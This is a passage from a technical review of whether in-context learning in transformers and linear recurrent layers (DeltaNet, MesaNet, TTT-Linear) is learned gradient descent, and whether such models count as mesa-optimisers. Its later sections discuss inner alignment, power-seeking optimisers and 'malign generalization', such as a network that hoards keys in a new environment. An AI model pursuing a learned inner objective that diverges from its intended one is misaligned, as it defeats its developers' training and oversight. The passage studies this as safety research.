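Stopping all updates more than quadruples perplexity, so these models depend heavily on what they write into their memories. Linear attention would also fail without updates, so this result is evidence of memory use, not of error correction. Removing the prediction raises perplexity by only about 3%, but it does not remove every possible correction, because the remaining gradient still depends on the current memory through the normalisation. Reversing the sign of the update severely damages performance because the other parameters had adapted to descent, and this test does not show how well a model retrained under ascent would perform.

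The small step sizes may help explain why removing the prediction has so little effect. The step size multiplied by the squared length of the key had a median between about 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the layer. Even at 0.04, a plain delta rule would need about 17 repetitions of a pair to halve its error. This is only a rough guide, because TTT-Linear also uses normalisation and updates in batches of 16 tokens.

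Error correction should matter most when a text replaces an earlier fact with a new one. Hu simulated this with a matrix memory that stored an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key. With a step size of 1 and no noise, the delta rule returned the new value almost perfectly. Its output favoured the new value less as the two copies of the key became less alike, while linear attention's output did not consistently favour either value at any noise level. The *War and Peace* experiment was not a controlled test of such replacements, so Hu proposes giving trained language models texts in which a stated fact changes and checking which version they recall.

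## Pretrained language models: whether in-context learning is gradient descent

Researchers have found a learned gradient step in networks that had little else to learn, because they were trained on regression problems or on sequences from simple dynamical systems. A language model trains on text, where worked examples of one task seldom appear in a row, yet it can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Two hypotheses connect this ability with gradient descent. Under the *fine-tuning hypothesis*, reading examples changes a language model's behaviour as gradient descent on its own parameters would. Under the *inner-model hypothesis*, the language model fits a much smaller model, such as a linear regression, inside its activations.

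The small-model experiments support only the inner-model hypothesis, but most experiments on pretrained models test the fine-tuning hypothesis. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the literature uses "gradient descent" for both hypotheses, and they call the fine-tuning hypothesis the "strong" correspondence.

### Attention as a "meta-gradient"

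Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed the fine-tuning hypothesis for GPT models. They drop the softmax from attention and separate the tokens of the worked examples, $x'_i$, from those of the new case, $x_j$. For a query vector $q$, the layer's output is then

$$\Big(\sum_j (W_Vx_j)(W_Kx_j)^\top+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q.$$

The first sum is the matrix the layer would use without examples, and the second is what the examples add to it. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each pairing an error signal with an input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the keys $W_Kx'_i$ as inputs and the values $W_Vx'_i$ as error signals, which they call "meta-gradients". On this reading, a GPT model computes gradients from the examples and applies them to itself through attention.

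Dai and colleagues' algebra is correct apart from the missing softmax, but it holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In the hand-written construction of gradient descent, the value of each example is the error $W_0x_i-y_i$, and training has to find matrices that produce it. Dai and colleagues don't require the values to be errors, and they don't specify a loss that the update lowers.

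Any sequence of changes $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ is gradient descent with step size $h$ if we define the loss afterwards as $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) concede this about a similar derivation of their own in *Learning without training*. Writing the changes as gradient descent therefore cannot show whether a model learns, so the case for the fine-tuning hypothesis depends on experiments.

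### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. Each model either read up to 32 worked examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on the same examples and then answered without them. To make fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as they could, the researchers updated only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy in per cent.

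| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five grades) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB (inference) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

Gaps of 15 points or more are hard to reconcile with a claim that the two procedures are the same. Dai and colleagues instead emphasise the overlap in correct answers. Of the cases that the model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. But an accurate method gets most cases right whatever its mechanism. On SST2 the smaller model's overlap was 92%, about the same as its accuracy with prompting on the whole dataset.

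They also measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the attention layers' outputs, and compared the directions of the two changes. The cosine similarity averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with roughly zero for random changes. Both procedures make the model better at the same task, which could by itself explain a similarity of this size.

Dai and colleagues also added a running average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and average accuracy on six prompted tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for their interpretation, but also note that the average favours recent tokens, which earlier work had already found to help language modelling.

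### Untrained models as a control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Let $z$ be that output, and suppose two methods add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$ to it, each with three times the squared length of $z$. Both new outputs are then about twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two changes point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Because both contain $-z$, their cosine similarity is about 1/4, even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

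They then ran the same test on a network with random weights. Any similarity in an untrained network cannot come from a learned optimiser. The random network scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets, for example 0.09 against 0.05 on SST2. On a corrected measure of how the attention weights changed, the trained model scored higher on three of the five, but by a wide margin only on SST5. These results undermine most, though perhaps not all, of the internal evidence for the fine-tuning hypothesis.

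Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference between prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers after it. They remove this difference with a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer separately on its own guess at the next token. With this variant, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for output changes and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention changes. These scores are still low, and part of the improvement may come from the variant's larger updates.

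### Example order, accuracy and calibration

Shen and colleagues tested whether prompting is as insensitive to the order of the examples as batch gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied much more under prompting than after fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, and that order then matters. But Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found both less sensitive to order than prompting.

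Sensitivity to example order is a poor test of the inner-model hypothesis, because the results of the delta rule and of the gradient-descent construction in stacked causal layers also depend on order. An order effect rules out an exact batch gradient step, but not most of the inner optimisers that a left-to-right model could plausibly run.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on one to eight examples. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave predictions that were closer to each other than either was to a fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning needed far more data. With eight examples, it reached 42% on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. With 512, it reached 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with a few examples.

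To test for an inner model, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, because the constructions place the inner model's starting weights there. This is a weak test, since the fine-tuning minimised the language-modelling loss, whereas an inner regression would minimise its own loss. They also argued that the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. But rotating all the token vectors, and adjusting the trained matrices to match, turns a sparse matrix into a dense one that runs the same algorithm.

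Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, made a similar comparison on newer Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples produced different activations, with the largest differences in the middle layers. With four examples, a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters scored 85.4% on SST2 when prompted and 65.2% when fine-tuned. On a set of true-or-false questions, its confidence was off by 0.07 on average when prompted and by 0.29 when fine-tuned. When Mishra and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce the activations from prompting and then fine-tuned it on the labels, its SST2 accuracy rose to 90.4%. This shows that there are weights that imitate prompting more closely, but ordinary gradient descent on the labels does not reach them.

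In-context learning and gradient descent differ most clearly on long documents. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) applies a gradient step after every 128 tokens of input, updating one set of feed-forward matrices in the last quarter of the model's layers. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had an average loss of 3.093 with a context window of about 2,000 tokens. Extending the window to 32,000 tokens lowered the loss only to 3.091, while adding gradient steps with the short window lowered it to 2.922.

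The result was the reverse on question answering and other long-context benchmarks. Cutting the context to the short window lowered models' scores by 6 to 50 points, and gradient steps on the full document recovered none of the loss. Saka concludes that the steps adapt a model to a document's style and vocabulary, whereas attention retrieves its content. These gradient steps and attention are not interchangeable ways of using the same text, though updates to other matrices might behave differently.

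### Context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues look for the implicit update in the feed-forward network that follows attention. Let $W$ be that network's first matrix, $a$ the attention output for a query without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. Define

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Then $(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa_C$, so removing the context and adding $\Delta W$ to the weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The identity is exact and holds for both softmax attention and recurrent layers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token and every layer of a standard transformer.

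The identity also holds for untrained networks, so it provides no evidence about learning. The update also depends on the query through $a$ and $a_C$, so it changes with each query, whereas fine-tuning gives one set of weights for all queries. Dherin and colleagues tried to address this in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression by fitting a single update to as many as 100 queries that shared a context. As the number of queries grew, the update worked better on new ones, and its accuracy approached that of the model with the full context. They also found that the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning steps. Both results are better evidence than the identity, but they come from networks trained on regression. Innocenti and Achour likewise leave models trained on language to future work.

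*In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests how far the match with gradient descent extends when a model also receives retrieved documents. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on a simplified version of this problem, and a linear layer they trained closely matched that step. They then added nonlinear layers and used real data. The match remained good for bicycle rentals, where the features are bounded, but worsened for Californian house prices, where they are skewed. For large language models, they trained a separate network to predict the weight changes that gradient descent would make, which improved question answering. They chose gradient descent as that network's target themselves, and they write that their theory is not "a literal model of LLM computation".

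### Rival accounts

Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris, England with London and Spain with Madrid, and then gives Germany. No procedure could work out "Berlin" from those three pairs alone. The model must already associate Germany with Berlin, and the examples only indicate that it should name a capital rather than, say, a language or another country. This account is known as task recognition. Shen and colleagues suggest it because it would explain why a few examples in a prompt can do as much as hundreds in fine-tuning.

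The Bayesian account is more general. Xie and colleagues, as Dai and colleagues summarise their work, hold that a language model infers a concept shared by the examples, which it learned in pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this idea to large models. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and possible concepts $c$, it amounts to

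$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Each example shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it. Task recognition is the case where the concepts are a list of known tasks.

Olsson and colleagues instead attribute in-context learning to induction heads. This matching mechanism predicted worse than regression on synthetic data, but it is well suited to the repetition in text.

Some prompts would distinguish these accounts. The table uses an inner regression that has had enough steps to fit its examples.

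| Prompt | Inner regression | Recognition of a known task | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar numerical rule, with a query beyond the examples | Extends the rule | Applies the closest familiar rule | Stays within the range of the example answers |
| Countries paired with the wrong capitals by some consistent rule | Moves towards the wrong rule | Still gives the true capital | Copies an earlier answer |
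| An invented word, repeated after its first use | Returns what followed it | Has no known task to apply | Returns what followed it |

Exact repetition does not distinguish regression from induction heads. If "Hakuna" has been followed by "Matata" three times and by another word once, an induction head gives "Matata" three quarters of the weight. Least squares does the same if the key for "Hakuna" is orthogonal to the others. von Oswald and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. This is reasonable, but it makes the gradient account harder to test on text, because simple copying then counts as evidence for it.

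Bayesian inference and gradient descent can also predict the same answers. If regression weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, the Bayesian estimate is the regularised least-squares solution with $\lambda=1$. A network could reach this estimate by gradient descent, so the Bayesian account may describe the answer that an inner optimiser computes. The two accounts predict different answers only when the task lies outside the model's prior. A model restricted to known concepts then uses the nearest one, as some small networks trained on Markov chains did, while a general regression learns the new task.

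Success from a handful of examples does not rule out gradient descent, because a gradient learner can also do this if it starts from good weights and has a step size suited to the usual tasks. A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts, such as recalling a country's capital for one and fitting a rule for another. None of the comparisons with fine-tuning intervenes on the quantities in an inner regression, so they cannot show that a language model runs one.

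### Pretrained linear recurrent models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from softmax transformers. Linear recurrent language models also learn from worked examples, since several of the billion-parameter models trained alongside MesaNet did slightly better than the transformer at unscrambling words. It is not yet clear what their memories contribute. Linear attention keeps its memory in only one matrix per head, which a researcher can examine or replace, so an inner model should be easier to find there than in a softmax transformer.

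Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network in a regression experiment. With attention, each additional example changed the implicit weights less than the one before. With the recurrent network, the changes stayed large and erratic. They offer this as a reason why standard recurrent networks are poor at in-context learning. The result does not apply to linear attention or Mamba, whose memories follow different update rules.

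The most direct recent comparison is Saka's, which includes hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers.

| Model | Attention | Books | Loss reduction from gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.8% |

These gains are at each model's best learning rate. At the rate that suited Qwen3-4B, the gradient steps made Qwen3.5-4B worse on all 12 books tested. Saka concludes that the delta-rule layers already perform the adaptation that gradient steps would add.

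This explanation is possible, but the experiment does not establish it. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are different releases and may differ in their training as well as their attention. Saka also recomputed each 2,000-token window from scratch. If this also reset the delta-rule memory, the memory could not have carried anything over from earlier in the book, whereas the gradient steps did. Switching off the memory's updates, or keeping its contents from one window to the next, would test the explanation more directly. Even if the explanation is right, the optimiser is one that engineers built into DeltaNet.

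Hu's experiments on TTT-Linear also concern a built-in optimiser. The main theoretical result for Mamba covers only a simplified layer. No published study appears to have found a learned optimiser in any pretrained linear recurrent language model, including Mamba.

To find one, researchers would first have to show that the memory pairs each example input in a prompt with its answer. They could then swap the memories from two prompts that teach different rules, and check whether the model applies the other prompt's rule to new inputs, including inputs found in neither prompt. In a hybrid model, they would also have to block the softmax layers' access to the examples, because those layers could otherwise supply the rule.

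## Whether these models are mesa-optimisers

No one has yet found a learned optimiser in a pretrained linear recurrent language model, so the candidates for mesa-optimisation are small trained networks and layers with a built-in optimiser. The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues sets four conditions: a mesa-optimiser runs an internal search; the search covers a space of possible outputs, plans or policies; the mesa-optimiser scores these by an objective that it represents explicitly; and the base optimiser found the mesa-optimiser. They add that the model comes to optimise because doing so is useful for its task.

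### The definition applied to four models

The one-layer linear network that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression meets the last condition, since ordinary training produced it. The possible matrices of regression weights $W$ form a plausible search space, because each $W$ is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, much like a policy, and one can read the layer's $W$ off its outputs. Search is harder to identify, because the layer starts from a fixed $W$, updates it once and stops. It never compares two settings of $W$, and on inputs larger than those in training it makes the update even when this worsens its predictions.

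It is also unclear which objective the layer has. For a prediction $p=Wx$ and a single-number target $y$, a gradient step multiplies the input $x$ by minus the slope of the loss with respect to $p$. Starting from zero weights, the slopes for three common losses are

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(y-p)^2}_{\text{slope }-y},\qquad \underbrace{-yp}_{\text{slope }-y},\qquad \underbrace{\log(1+e^{-yp})}_{\text{slope }-y/2}.$$

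The third is the loss of logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. With these labels, all three losses give the memory $\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$ up to a constant factor, so inspecting the layer can't reveal which loss it is lowering. The ambiguity shrinks if training gives the inner model nonzero starting weights, as in the next-token experiments, because the layer then has to compute an error.

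The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* is more dismissive and points out that a one-layer linear transformer is equivalent to one matrix multiplication. This is true for a fixed set of examples, but the layer computes a new matrix from each new set, which is why it might count as a learner.

The case for calling deep linear networks mesa-optimisers is stronger. Each layer works on the errors left by earlier layers, so later revisions depend on the results of earlier ones. In the hand-written construction, the target part of each token holds that example's current error. Vladymyrov and colleagues showed that a layer can also respond to the sum of the squared targets. From the second layer on, this sum is the squared-error loss, up to a constant, provided no earlier layer has rescaled the targets. A deep linear network can therefore represent its objective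 explicitly. However, it uses the loss to set how far it shrinks its predictions rather than to choose between candidates, and the number of layers fixes how many revisions it makes.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues compressed a six-layer network to a few numbers per attention head, but found the resulting formula difficult to interpret as mesa-optimisation. They still conclude that their networks are "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs", and ask for more work outside this controlled setting.

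DeltaNet computes the error $v_t-S_{t-1}k_t$ at every token, so it represents more of an objective than the one-layer network does. But engineers wrote its update rule, and von Oswald and colleagues describe the layer as "hardwired" to take its gradient step. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, Universal Planning Networks, which plan by running gradient descent inside the network. They call that optimisation built-in and contrast it with work in which recurrent networks learned an optimisation algorithm. By the same reasoning, DeltaNet's optimisation is also built-in.

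Training can change whether a DeltaNet layer optimises only by changing the write strengths. One could still call DeltaNet a mesa-optimiser, because the definition only requires the base optimiser to find a model that is an optimiser, and training does find DeltaNet's weights. But on that reading nearly every DeltaNet would qualify, including one with random weights.

MesaNet comes closest to search in the textbook sense. Its solver improves an approximate answer step by step, keeps track of the remaining error, and can stop once that error is small enough. It does not search through regression models, though. The best-fitting memory is the matrix $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}$, which the layer never computes. Instead, it looks for the corrected query $z$ that minimises

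$$\tfrac12\,z^\top(H_t+\Lambda)\,z-q_t^\top z,$$

and multiplies the result by $G_t$. All the ingredients of this objective are present in the layer, but engineers chose its form.

The 2023 Mesa layer reaches the same least-squares answer as the newer layer by updating an inverse matrix, so it has no approximate answers to improve. Only the newer layer searches, even though the two give the same output for every input if neither forgets and both use the same penalty. The definition allows layers with identical outputs to differ in whether they search, but in this case the search clause distinguishes only between two ways of solving the same equations.

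| Model | Internal search | Search space | Explicit objective | Found by training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer linear network | No, it takes one fixed step | Regression weights | No, several losses give the same step from zero | Yes | Qualifies only if a single gradient step counts as search |
| Deep linear network | Partly, each layer builds on earlier errors | Regression weights | Partly, it holds the errors and can compute the loss | Yes | Closest to the 2019 sense |
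| DeltaNet | Partly, one correction per token | Memory matrices | Partly, it computes the error on the latest pair | No, only the keys, values and gates | Optimiser by design |
| MesaNet | Yes, the solver iterates | Corrected queries | Yes, as a system of equations | No for the solver, partly for the objective | Optimiser by design |

None of the four models meets every condition without qualification. The search is clearest in MesaNet, but engineers built it into the model. It is weakest in the one-layer network, which had to learn it during training.

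### The Alignment Forum exchange

Researchers argued over these conditions in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum that summarises the 2022 experiments. One commenter, davidad, called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another accepted this only in a technical sense, arguing that most of what makes optimisers dangerous, such as a tendency to seek power, depends on the objective scoring outputs by their consequences in the world, which a regression loss does not do.

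The reply was that the 2019 definition does not include any condition about power or consequences. The trained networks run gradient descent, which is an optimisation algorithm, on squared error, which is an objective. Hubinger and colleagues' standard example of an optimiser is ordinary training, which just adjusts parameters to lower a loss and would not count if optimisers had to be power-seeking. This convincingly answers the point about power, at least as a matter of definition.

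The 2019 paper also supports this side. It cites RL², in which a recurrent network learns a procedure for reinforcement learning, as an example of a network that learned an optimisation algorithm. The forum summary's author puts the gradient-descent results in the same category as RL², and finds the evidence about mechanism more interesting than the label.

A commenter, nostalgebraist, made a different objection, based on the requirement that the system represent its objective explicitly. A program that can differentiate any function it is given is different from one that computes a single function which happens to be the derivative of another. The trained transformers are of the second kind. They have no general method for taking gradients, and nobody could redirect them from squared error to, say, absolute error. If a system can't adapt to a change of objective, nostalgebraist argued, calling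 it an optimiser is "vacuous", because any program's behaviour happens to maximise some function.

The fixed loss matters when the data contain errors. For the input–target pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), a step on squared error starting from zero is proportional to the sum of target times input, 2 + 8 + 2 = 12. If a typing error turns the 4 into 40, the sum becomes 84 and the step is seven times as long. A step on absolute error uses only the signs of the targets, so its sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 in both cases. A network that could be redirected could switch to absolute error when the data contain such mistakes. The linear layer cannot, because its values are linear functions of the tokens and no linear function gives the sign of a number.

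The layer is more flexible in which targets it fits. In the hand-written construction, the value matrix computes the error $W_0x-y$. Inserting a matrix $R$ in front of $y$ makes a one-layer network take a step towards predicting $Ry$ instead, with the keys, queries and output projection unchanged. MesaNet separates the targets from the solver more cleanly. Its solver uses only keys and queries, and the values enter only through $G_t$, so replacing the values changes the regression targets but not the solver. These models are therefore retargetable within a family of least-squares problems, with the data in the prompt determining which one they solve, but they are not retargetable between kinds of loss.

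The charge of vacuity is right about descriptions made up after the fact, since any sequence of weight changes is gradient descent on some loss, as Dherin and colleagues concede. The squared-error account of the one-layer network is less vulnerable to this charge because it predicted how the network would fail on unfamiliar inputs. Nostalgebraist grants that it is meaningful to say the network implements "gradient descent on squared error", as long as the whole phrase names one fixed operation. The disagreement is about whether such an operation should be called an optimiser.

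The 2019 paper requires an optimiser's objective to be explicitly represented, but does not say that it must be swappable. It refers to "the base objective" and "the mesa-objective", as though each optimiser had only one, and a training run does keep the same loss throughout. Swapping is still a sensible practical test for explicit representation. If researchers can change one part of a network and the rest then works towards a different goal, that part represents the objective.

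The forum summary's author accepted that it makes sense to think of an optimiser as a retargetable search process, and edited the post to link to nostalgebraist's comment. The author then asked whether a transformer would qualify if it contained a circuit that ran gradient descent on any of three losses, depending on the prompt, and whether it would qualify if no prompt could switch the loss but a researcher could do so by changing one parameter. The author also asked how much of a circuit can change before it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target, and suspected that there is no clear cut-off, as with terms such as "agent".

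A circuit that switches losses according to the prompt would be better evidence of mesa-optimisation than one that researchers have to edit, because the network itself would have to track which loss applies. Researchers could look for such a circuit by training a network on two kinds of regression prompt, one with ordinary noise and one with occasional gross errors, each beginning with a marker for its kind. If the circuit exists, copying the marker's internal representation from one kind of prompt to the other should change how the network treats an outlier, while the same layers still do the fitting. If each kind of prompt used a separate circuit, nostalgebraist's objection would still stand.

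### Learning to optimise because that is the task

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimisation from meta-optimisation, where the task is itself to optimise. A meta-learning system that learns to tune gradient descent produces a kind of learned optimiser, but not the kind they say they are interested in. Mesa-optimisation can arise on any task where optimising helps the model. The distinction is not entirely clear, since their 2019 paper cites the same work by Andrychowicz and colleagues both as an example of tuning gradient descent by meta-learning and as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms.

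The 2022 experiments are on the meta-learning side, since every prompt was a regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues connect in-context learning with meta-learning, but still call the trained transformers mesa-optimisers. The sceptical forum poster objects that these models were "very specifically and intentionally trained" to learn from examples, whereas GPT's developers wanted a next-word predictor and got in-context learning as a by-product. Shen and colleagues likewise distinguish in-context learning that a model is explicitly trained to do from the kind that emerges in language models. Finding a regression algorithm inside a network trained only to fit regressions is weak evidence that optimisation arises as a means to something else.

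The 2023 experiments, which trained networks to predict the next vector in a sequence, partly address this concern. In one test, von Oswald and colleagues took a seven-layer softmax transformer trained only on such sequences and gave it regression examples in the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$. The network had never trained on this task, but its error fell as it saw more examples.

It also made the mistake one would expect from a network that learns to predict each vector from the one before it. Such a network learns the correct pairs, from $x_i$ to $y_i$, but also useless ones, from $y_i$ to the next input $x_{i+1}$. Ten examples give ten correct pairs and nine useless ones. In these prompts, the inputs had a standard normal distribution and the correct rule was a rotation or reflection $W^*$. The useless pairs therefore add nothing on average to the sum of targets times inputs, but they double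 the sum of inputs times inputs. As the number of examples grows, least squares tends to $\frac12W^*$, so its predictions are half the right length.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that the network fell short of the best regression, and that its error curve resembled that of least squares run on the same overlapping pairs. Both curves rose briefly before they fell, a pattern also seen in large language models. Placing a specially tuned token after each example, to separate $y_i$ from $x_{i+1}$, improved the network's results considerably.

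This is some of the best evidence for an inner objective in the 2019 sense. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in an unfamiliar setting, and the network kept fitting each vector to its predecessor when the task required something else. The evidence does not show which algorithm the network uses, since any method that fits the same pairs equally well would make the same mistake.

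The 2023 set-up is also closer to meta-learning than it first appears. Von Oswald and colleagues compare the random matrices that generate the training sequences to the task-specific variables of multitask learning. When all sequences shared one matrix, the signs of a regression algorithm almost vanished. Although the next-token loss did not specify regression, the data made it almost unavoidable. The distinction between mesa-optimisation and meta-learning would matter most for text, which is a harder case because it mixes many kinds of prediction problem.

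### A learned objective without a learned optimiser

MesaNet raises a complication that the 2019 terms do not cover. Hubinger and colleagues ask when a learned model will be an optimiser and what its objective will be if it is one. They assume that training produces both the optimiser and its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that in MesaNet, training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

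The 2023 paper is less careful. It introduces the original Mesa layer by assuming that mesa-optimisation is desirable and making it "built-in by default", which is close to a contradiction under the 2019 definition. "Built-in optimiser with a partly learned objective" is clumsier but more accurate, because engineers fixed the objective's squared-error form. This description also leaves the 2019 paper's second question open, because nobody specifies what each head of a MesaNet will fit.

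### Is the term too narrow?

Some researchers think the 2019 definition picks out the wrong class of systems. They argue that humans probably don't meet it, since the brain is unlikely to contain a part that explicitly represents a single objective for the rest to maximise. Yet the 2019 paper uses human brains as its analogy for a mesa-optimiser, with evolution as the base optimiser. They also point to a small network trained in a game where an agent collects keys to open chests. The network runs no search and only learns to head for the nearest key, but in a new environment it behaves like an agent whose goal is to hoard keys. They prefer the term "malign generalization", which covers any system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its intended objective does not.

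Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger nevertheless defends a definition based on mechanism. Two models with different objectives may have the same training loss, as with the red doors in the 2019 paper, so which one training produces must depend on the internal structures it favours. Estimating how likely an optimiser is therefore requires knowing what one looks like inside. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger agrees, and sees this as part of the problem.

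This defence fits the two Mesa layers poorly. Given the same keys, values and queries, they agree on all inputs, not only on training data, so whether a layer uses search makes no difference to how it generalises. The defence works better for the one-layer network trained on sequences that shared a matrix. A network that has stored a matrix and a network that fits one can do equally well on those sequences, but only the second can adapt when the matrix changes, and researchers can tell them apart by inspecting their weights.

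### Search and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try out many candidates and return the best. A controller acts within a single course of events, adjusting as it goes. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a set point and turns the heating on or off. Both selection processes and controllers can be described as pursuing an objective, but the 2019 definition is about selection.

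DeltaNet looks much more like a controller. At each token, it computes an error, corrects its memory in proportion, and moves on without comparing alternative corrections. MesaNet's solver is closer to selection because it works through several approximate answers before returning one. A deep linear network falls in between because it makes a handful of revisions. On this view, a few steps of gradient descent do little searching, because the result depends mostly on whatever set the starting point and produced the error signal. In the one-layer network, training determined the step size and how examples enter the error, and the layer only carries out the step.

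Others use "search" for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, however few candidates it examines. They point out that capable problem-solvers spend little time listing options and much more on subproblems and analogies. By this standard, it would not matter that the one-layer network doesn't compare candidates, and the 2023 Mesa layer would count as much as its successor. But generality would matter a great deal, and least squares is a narrow class of problems. The two usages depend on different features of these models, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other.

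### Does training favour general search?

Hubinger's case for expecting search is that search is relatively simple and generalises well. A short program that searches for good moves can replace a long list of what to do in each position. If training is biased towards simple solutions, it should tend to produce search.

The compressed six-layer network gives this argument some support, because training produced a procedure with a very short description even though nothing in the loss rewarded brevity. The small-model results also weaken an older objection, that an internal optimisation algorithm is too inefficient for training to find. Training produced something that behaves much like an iterative solver within six or seven layers of attention.

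Sceptics reply that description length is the wrong measure of the resources an algorithm needs. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, and will often accept a longer running time to get them. Training, by contrast, adjusts a computation with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory. Search takes up layers and memory that the network could use for better rules of thumb. An ordinary transformer also cannot call the same module repeatedly, so every additional step of an algorithm needs another layer with its own weights. These sceptics expect networks to mix fragments of optimisation with learned shortcuts, as a chess grandmaster with one second to move relies on patterns learned over years of slower analysis. They predict, for example, that networks trained on packing problems will not rediscover the standard algorithms for them.

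The trained linear networks fit parts of both accounts. Their basic procedure is general, since it works for matrices that were not in the training data. But training also tuned the step sizes and other constants to the kind of sequence it used. This tuning lets the networks do a lot with few layers, but it also makes them overshoot when inputs are larger than usual. Recurrent designs can repeat a step without needing new weights each time. MesaNet can run the same solver 30 times with one set of weights, and DeltaNet reuses its update at every token. The sceptics accept that they would have to reconsider their argument for an architecture with more repetition, though engineers chose the repeated step in these two cases.

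## What the findings imply for inner alignment

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict the next vector in a sequence. For these networks, unlike most, researchers can write down an inner objective and compare it with the training loss. In one of the experiments the two objectives differ, which makes it a small test case for inner alignment.

### The base and inner objectives compared

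Both objectives are squared prediction errors. The base objective, the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, measures how well the network predicts vectors it has not yet seen, averaged over all sequences. The inner objective, the regression loss $L_t(\Phi)$, measures how well the inner learner fits the vectors already seen in a single sequence.

Fitting the past improves the forecast if one linear rule with Gaussian noise generates the whole sequence. The least-squares matrix is then the maximum-likelihood estimate of that rule. Adding a penalty on large weights makes it the most probable rule under a Gaussian prior.

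A low inner loss does not by itself guarantee a good forecast. With ten-dimensional vectors and no noise, infinitely many matrices fit five pairs perfectly but make different forecasts. A small penalty on matrix size selects roughly the smallest of these, which forecasts only the part of the next vector that the five pairs determine. Training also sets the inner learner's step sizes and starting weights to suit the next-token loss, so the base objective controls how far the network optimises the inner objective.

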